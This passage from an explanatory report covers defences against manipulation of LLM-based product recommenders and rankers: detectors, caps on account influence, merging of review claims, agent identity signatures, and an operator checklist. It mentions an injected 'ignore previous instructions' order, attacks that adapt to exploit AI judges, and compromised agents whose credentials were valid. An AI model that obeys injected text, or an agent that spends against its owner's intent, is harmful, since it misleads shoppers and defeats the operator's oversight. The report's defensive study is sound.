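A detector that looks for unpredictable wording caught only 2% of the manipulated texts on Amazon and 1% on Yelp. GuardAgent was weakest when the attacker replaced words with plausible synonyms.

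GuardAgent also caught every example of one type of attack that was missing from its training. However, that attack was easy to recognise, at least in the published example, which contains rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore previous instructions. The attackers had tuned their text only to influence the recommender, and none could test it against GuardAgent and revise it until it passed.

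Half of the test texts were manipulated, but manipulation is probably much rarer in a real shop, so a larger share of the listings that GuardAgent flagged there would be honest. If only 1% of listings were manipulated, the chance that a flagged Amazon listing was one of them would be:

(0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 23%

About three-quarters of the sellers GuardAgent flagged would be honest. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences. GuardAgent also needs correct labels to learn from, and some of its warning signs, such as exaggerated praise, are common in ordinary advertising.

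Running this kind of detector on everything would be expensive, because the strongest language models cost orders of magnitude more per query than small specialised ones, according to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*. Platforms reduce the cost by sending easy cases to small models and only ambiguous ones to large models. An attacker could exploit this by making its text look like an easy case.

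### Limiting the influence of each account

A limit on influence can work even if the operator doesn't recognise the attacker. Suppose a kettle has 1,000 honest ratings with an average of 3.0, and its seller adds 100 fake ratings of 5. The average rises to:

(1,000 × 3 + 100 × 5) / 1,100 = 3.18

Now suppose the shop gives new accounts a tenth of the normal weight. If all the honest ratings come from established accounts and all the fake ones from new accounts, the 100 fakes count as only ten ratings:

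(1,000 × 3 + 10 × 5) / 1,010 = 3.02

The seller now needs 1,000 fake accounts to reach a rating of 3.18. If that rating is worth $500 in extra profit, the attack is profitable only if each account costs less than $0.50.

| Cost of a credible account | Seller's gain with no cap, using 100 accounts | Seller's gain with the cap, using 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$500 | −$9,500 |
| $1 | $400 | −$500 |
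| $0.10 | $490 | $400 |

The cap cuts an account's weight tenfold, which lowers the seller's break-even cost per account from $5 to $0.50. It therefore protects the shop against at most a tenfold fall in the cost of an account. AI agents make it cheaper to give each account a believable history, as the Agent4SR experiments on fake customers showed, but the seller still has to pay for anything else the shop requires, such as a phone number, a payment card or a purchase. A seller can also open accounts early and wait until they gain full weight.

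The cap also silences honest newcomers. Suppose the kettle's maker has switched to cheaper parts, and 200 of the 1,000 honest ratings come from new customers who give it a 2. The other 800 are from established customers and average 3.25, so the overall average is still 3.0. With the cap, it becomes:

(800 × 3.25 + 20 × 2) / 820 = 3.22

Here the cap distorted the rating by 0.22 points without any attack, which is more than the 100 fake accounts could have distorted it without the cap. An operator should therefore check how new and established customers' ratings differ before choosing a weight.

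### Averages that resist extreme values

Statisticians often use averages that give less weight to extreme values, but these can fail on a five-point scale. Suppose the 1,000 honest ratings contain 200 of each score from 1 to 5, and an attacker adds 100 fake 5s. A trimmed average that drops the top and bottom 10% would remove 110 ratings from each end. The remaining 880 average 3.23, compared with 3.18 without trimming. Trimming backfires because a fake 5 is no more extreme than a real one, and because it removes 110 genuine ratings of 1.

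The median, or middle rating, does better at first. It stays at 3 until the seller has added 200 fakes, and with 201 it jumps to 4. It therefore stops small attacks completely but rewards slightly larger ones. It is also coarse, since products with averages of 2.8 and 3.2 may have the same median.

### Merging repeated claims

A language model that reads reviews has no fixed formula for averaging them, and repetition alone can influence it. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured this on products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. They added one sentence of general praise to reviews of the product that a model ranked last in each of 20 categories. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product rose, although the praise described none of its features.

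Their defence has two parts. One runs extra searches to find a wider range of products, which improves the choice but doesn't address manipulation. The other, called SIEVE, processes the reviews before the model ranks anything:

1. It extracts claims about specific features, such as "the battery lasts all day", and discards general praise.
2. It merges claims that mean the same thing.
3. It records whether at least one reviewer made each positive or negative claim, without counting how many did.

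The researchers also tested invented claims about specific features. This table shows how many places the last-ranked product rose when GPT-5.5 did the ranking.

| Reviews containing an invented claim | No defence | Best earlier defence | SIEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 21 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 30 | 14 |

SIEVE makes repeating a lie much less useful but does not check whether a claim is true. When invented claims appeared in a fifth of the reviews, SIEVE did no better than the best earlier defence.

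Hou and colleagues also tried an attacker that knew how SIEVE worked, a stronger test than GuardAgent faced. The product rose five places with GPT-5.5 and seven with a Qwen model, compared with two for the original praise. But this attacker could not mention specific features, so the researchers did not test the obvious response to SIEVE, inventing many different claims instead of repeating one.

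Ignoring repetition also discards useful evidence. If 500 buyers report that a kettle leaks, SIEVE records the leak once, just as it would if one buyer had reported it. A rival could create the same record with a single false complaint. An operator might do better to count each extra report a little less than the one before, so that ten reports count twice as much as one and 100 count three times as much. Attackers would still gain from repetition, but they would need ten times as many accounts for each further gain of the same size.

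SIEVE did not make ordinary recommendations worse. With no attack, the share of relevant products in the top ten rose from 56.0% to 57.1% on Taobao, as judged by another language model. SIEVE increased the amount of text the models processed by about 70% and lengthened the wait from 20 to 23 seconds. A shop could avoid most of that delay by processing its reviews in advance.

### Proving who runs an agent

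The cost of an account depends partly on what a site requires to open one. Companies are developing ways for agents to prove their identity, which could make fake accounts more expensive and let operators hold someone responsible.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the most general method, Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one at a standard web address, and keeps the other private. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor can copy an agent's name but cannot produce the signature without the private key.

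The method is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted it in September 2026, but companies had already begun to use it. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the websites they serve, but the method is still niche on the open web. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and that Google began signing its crawlers' requests in June.

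A signature proves which company's key signed a request, but not which of that company's customers sent the agent or why. A dishonest customer's agent carries the same signature as every other customer's, so the website has to rely on the company to find and stop that customer. AgentLair, which sells tools for this purpose, makes the same point in *Web Bot Auth*, saying that the signature shows who is asking but not "who agreed to what".

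Card companies are also trying to verify shopping agents and what customers authorized them to do. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Mastercard and American Express are building Web Bot Auth into their own systems for agent payments, according to Digital Transactions. Mastercard is also working with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a customer authorized an agent to do. If a customer authorized a kettle for up to $40 and the agent bought a $300 coffee machine, the record would help settle the dispute.

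Another idea is an agent ID, which would name an individual agent and whoever is responsible for it, so that a site could look up the agent's past conduct. A personhood credential would instead let people prove that they are real and hold only one such credential, without revealing their names.

| Scheme | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Cost to privacy or openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Which company runs the agent | Which customer sent it, or why | Sites may refuse unsigned visitors |
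| Card-network records | What the customer authorized | That the seller is honest or the choice was good | More parties may learn about purchases |
| Agent ID | Which agent acted and who answers for it | That its next action will be honest | Sites could link an agent's activities |
| Personhood credential | That a real person holds it | That this person is the one acting | People without access to an issuer lose out |

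Security measures are already making the web less open. According to Crawlbase, Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its programme for verified bots on July 1, 2025, the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default and testing a way to charge them. Crawlbase sells web-scraping tools and so has an interest in open access, but its description of a web splitting into signed and unsigned lanes is plausible. Small developers and independent researchers could end up in the slower, unsigned lane.

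A verified party can still manipulate the optimizer. The seller who stuffs a title with keywords may have a registered business and a signed agent. Mastercard warns that credentials can be valid but "still misaligned with intent". One example is fraud by genuine sellers, which payment detectors often miss. People can also rent out credentials. If somebody will lend a personhood credential for $1, the $1 row of the table applies to the seller in the rating example, and the attack is profitable without the cap on new accounts but loses money with it. Identity checks therefore work best with limits on influence.

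### Hiding or randomizing the criteria

An operator can also make an objective harder to game by giving attackers less information about it. Google says that it withholds some details of how Search works because people would use them to manipulate results, and that it learned this after its founders published PageRank. Secrecy protects less against an attacker who can run many tests, as Lowd and Meek proved for simple filters. It also harms honest sellers, who can't find out how to improve and can't show that a decision was wrong.

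Randomizing the criteria can work even when the attacker knows all of them. Suppose a marketplace can check four signs of quality, each of which costs $10 to fake, and a place on the site is worth $30 to a bad seller. If the marketplace always checks the same sign, the seller fakes it and gains $20. If it picks one of the four at random after the seller applies, faking k of them gives a k/4 chance of success. The seller's average gain is then:

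30 × k/4 − 10 × k = −2.5 × k

The seller now loses money no matter how many signs it fakes. But if an AI agent cuts the cost of each fake to $5, the seller gains $2.50 for each sign it fakes, so it fakes all four and gains $10. Randomizing therefore makes an attacker fake more signs without making any of them harder to fake.

Checking one criterion at random also hurts honest sellers. A seller who meets three of the four criteria would be accepted or refused by chance, and an identical rival might get the opposite result. The marketplace could check all four criteria for every seller, which would be fairer but cost four times as much.

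### Learning from audited samples

A system that retrains on its own results can learn to favor whatever has gamed it, as the exam board did. An audit breaks this loop by checking some decisions against the quality the operator wants.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 listings and pays $20 to buy and test each one. Testing all of them would cost $200,000, while testing a random sample of 400 would cost $8,000. If 40 of the 400 turn out to be ranked far too high, the shop can estimate that 10% of all listings are, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It can also use the 400 results to correct its ranker.

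The sample has to be random. If the shop tests only listings its detector has flagged, it learns about false alarms but nothing about the manipulation it missed. The sample should also include products the ranker placed low, since the ranker may be wrong about them too. The main weakness is that 40 bad examples may not be enough to train a detector, especially if sellers change their methods before the next audit. A shop also has to pay for each label, whereas KataGo's developer could label new games automatically.

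### Signals that cost money to fake

A shop can also replace clicks with evidence that costs more to fake, such as purchases. A program can click on a listing almost for free. If the seller of a $30 kettle buys it through a fake account, the shop might keep a $3 commission and delivery might cost $5. Even if the seller gets the kettle back and resells it, each fake purchase costs $8, so 100 would cost $800.

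Returns may be better evidence than purchases, because a customer who is unhappy with a kettle has a reason to send it back. To game this signal, a seller would have to prevent real returns, for example by offering refunds outside the shop's system. Repeat purchases are useful evidence for coffee but not for kettles, which people seldom replace. Agents could weaken this signal too, because an agent that automatically reorders coffee creates repeat purchases whether or not its owner likes the coffee.

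These signals take weeks to arrive, so a ranker that relies on them will be slow to promote a good new product. They can also be unfair. Customers return a lot of clothing because it doesn't fit, so a shop should compare a shirt's return rate with that of other shirts. New sellers have no sales history. A shop can give them a chance by showing customers a few randomly chosen new products, which also produces data that sellers have had less opportunity to influence. It would have to limit the number of new products per seller, or an attacker could list hundreds to get more of these places.

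### Which defence should come first

Mathur and colleagues at Google argue in the S-CTS paper that large-scale detection is the main defence until marks of authenticity are universal and tamper-proof, because abusers can strip the marks out or use open-source video generators that don't add them. Detection also leaves most honest users alone. But attackers can keep changing tactics, and none of the results for SAFE, S-CTS or GuardAgent shows how they perform against an attacker that does so deliberately.

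Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare put more emphasis on authentication. Their case is convincing for payments, where the customer, the bank and the merchant already need to identify one another. It is weaker for web search and product reviews, because people who write useful pages can have good reasons to stay anonymous, and signing a page doesn't prevent it from being misleading.

Hardt and colleagues' strategic classification and Zhao's method for auctions both start from the objective instead. Hou and colleagues similarly contrast merging claims with trying to detect malicious ones. This approach doesn't require the operator to recognise an attacker, but it usually requires a good estimate of the cost of gaming. The worked examples above show how quickly protection disappears when that cost falls.

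For most rankers and recommenders, redesign should come first, because an operator can limit easily gained influence before it knows who will attack or how. Detection is still necessary for attacks that get past those limits, and authentication helps by keeping accounts hard to obtain. Training agents not to manipulate would reduce the problem at its source, but an operator can't control how other companies train the agents that use its system.

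### A checklist for an operator

The order runs from finding out how large the problem is, through changes that work against unrecognised attackers, to measures that need constant maintenance.

1. Check a random sample of decisions against real outcomes, including items the system refused or ranked low. Zhou's AI judge accepted more and more answers while the share that were correct stayed about the same.
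2. Before choosing a model, test it against an attacker that can adapt. Lunghi and colleagues' two fraud scorers looked almost equally good until they faced one.
3. Return decisions without scores where possible, and limit repeated attempts. BITE relied on scores from repeated attempts to learn an AI judge's weaknesses.
4. Remove influence that costs nothing. TrustRank did this to isolated link farms, and Hou and colleagues largely did it to repeated review claims.
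5. Give more weight to features that are expensive to fake, then check which honest users lose. Taking these costs into account helped Hardt and colleagues classify spam reviews, but Milli and colleagues showed that stricter rules can burden some groups more than others.
6. Keep agents' activity separate from people's in training data. On Moltbook, personalized recommendations for agents did no better than a list of popular forums.
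7. Ask agents that spend money for proof of identity and authority, but continue to score their behaviour. In Ogunsusi's simulation, some compromised agents with valid credentials still got payments approved.
8. Use detectors mainly to choose cases for human review. At GuardAgent's false alarm rate on Amazon, most flagged sellers would be honest if manipulation were rare.
9. Repeat the attack tests after every major update. KataGo remained beatable after its developer had trained it on known attacks.
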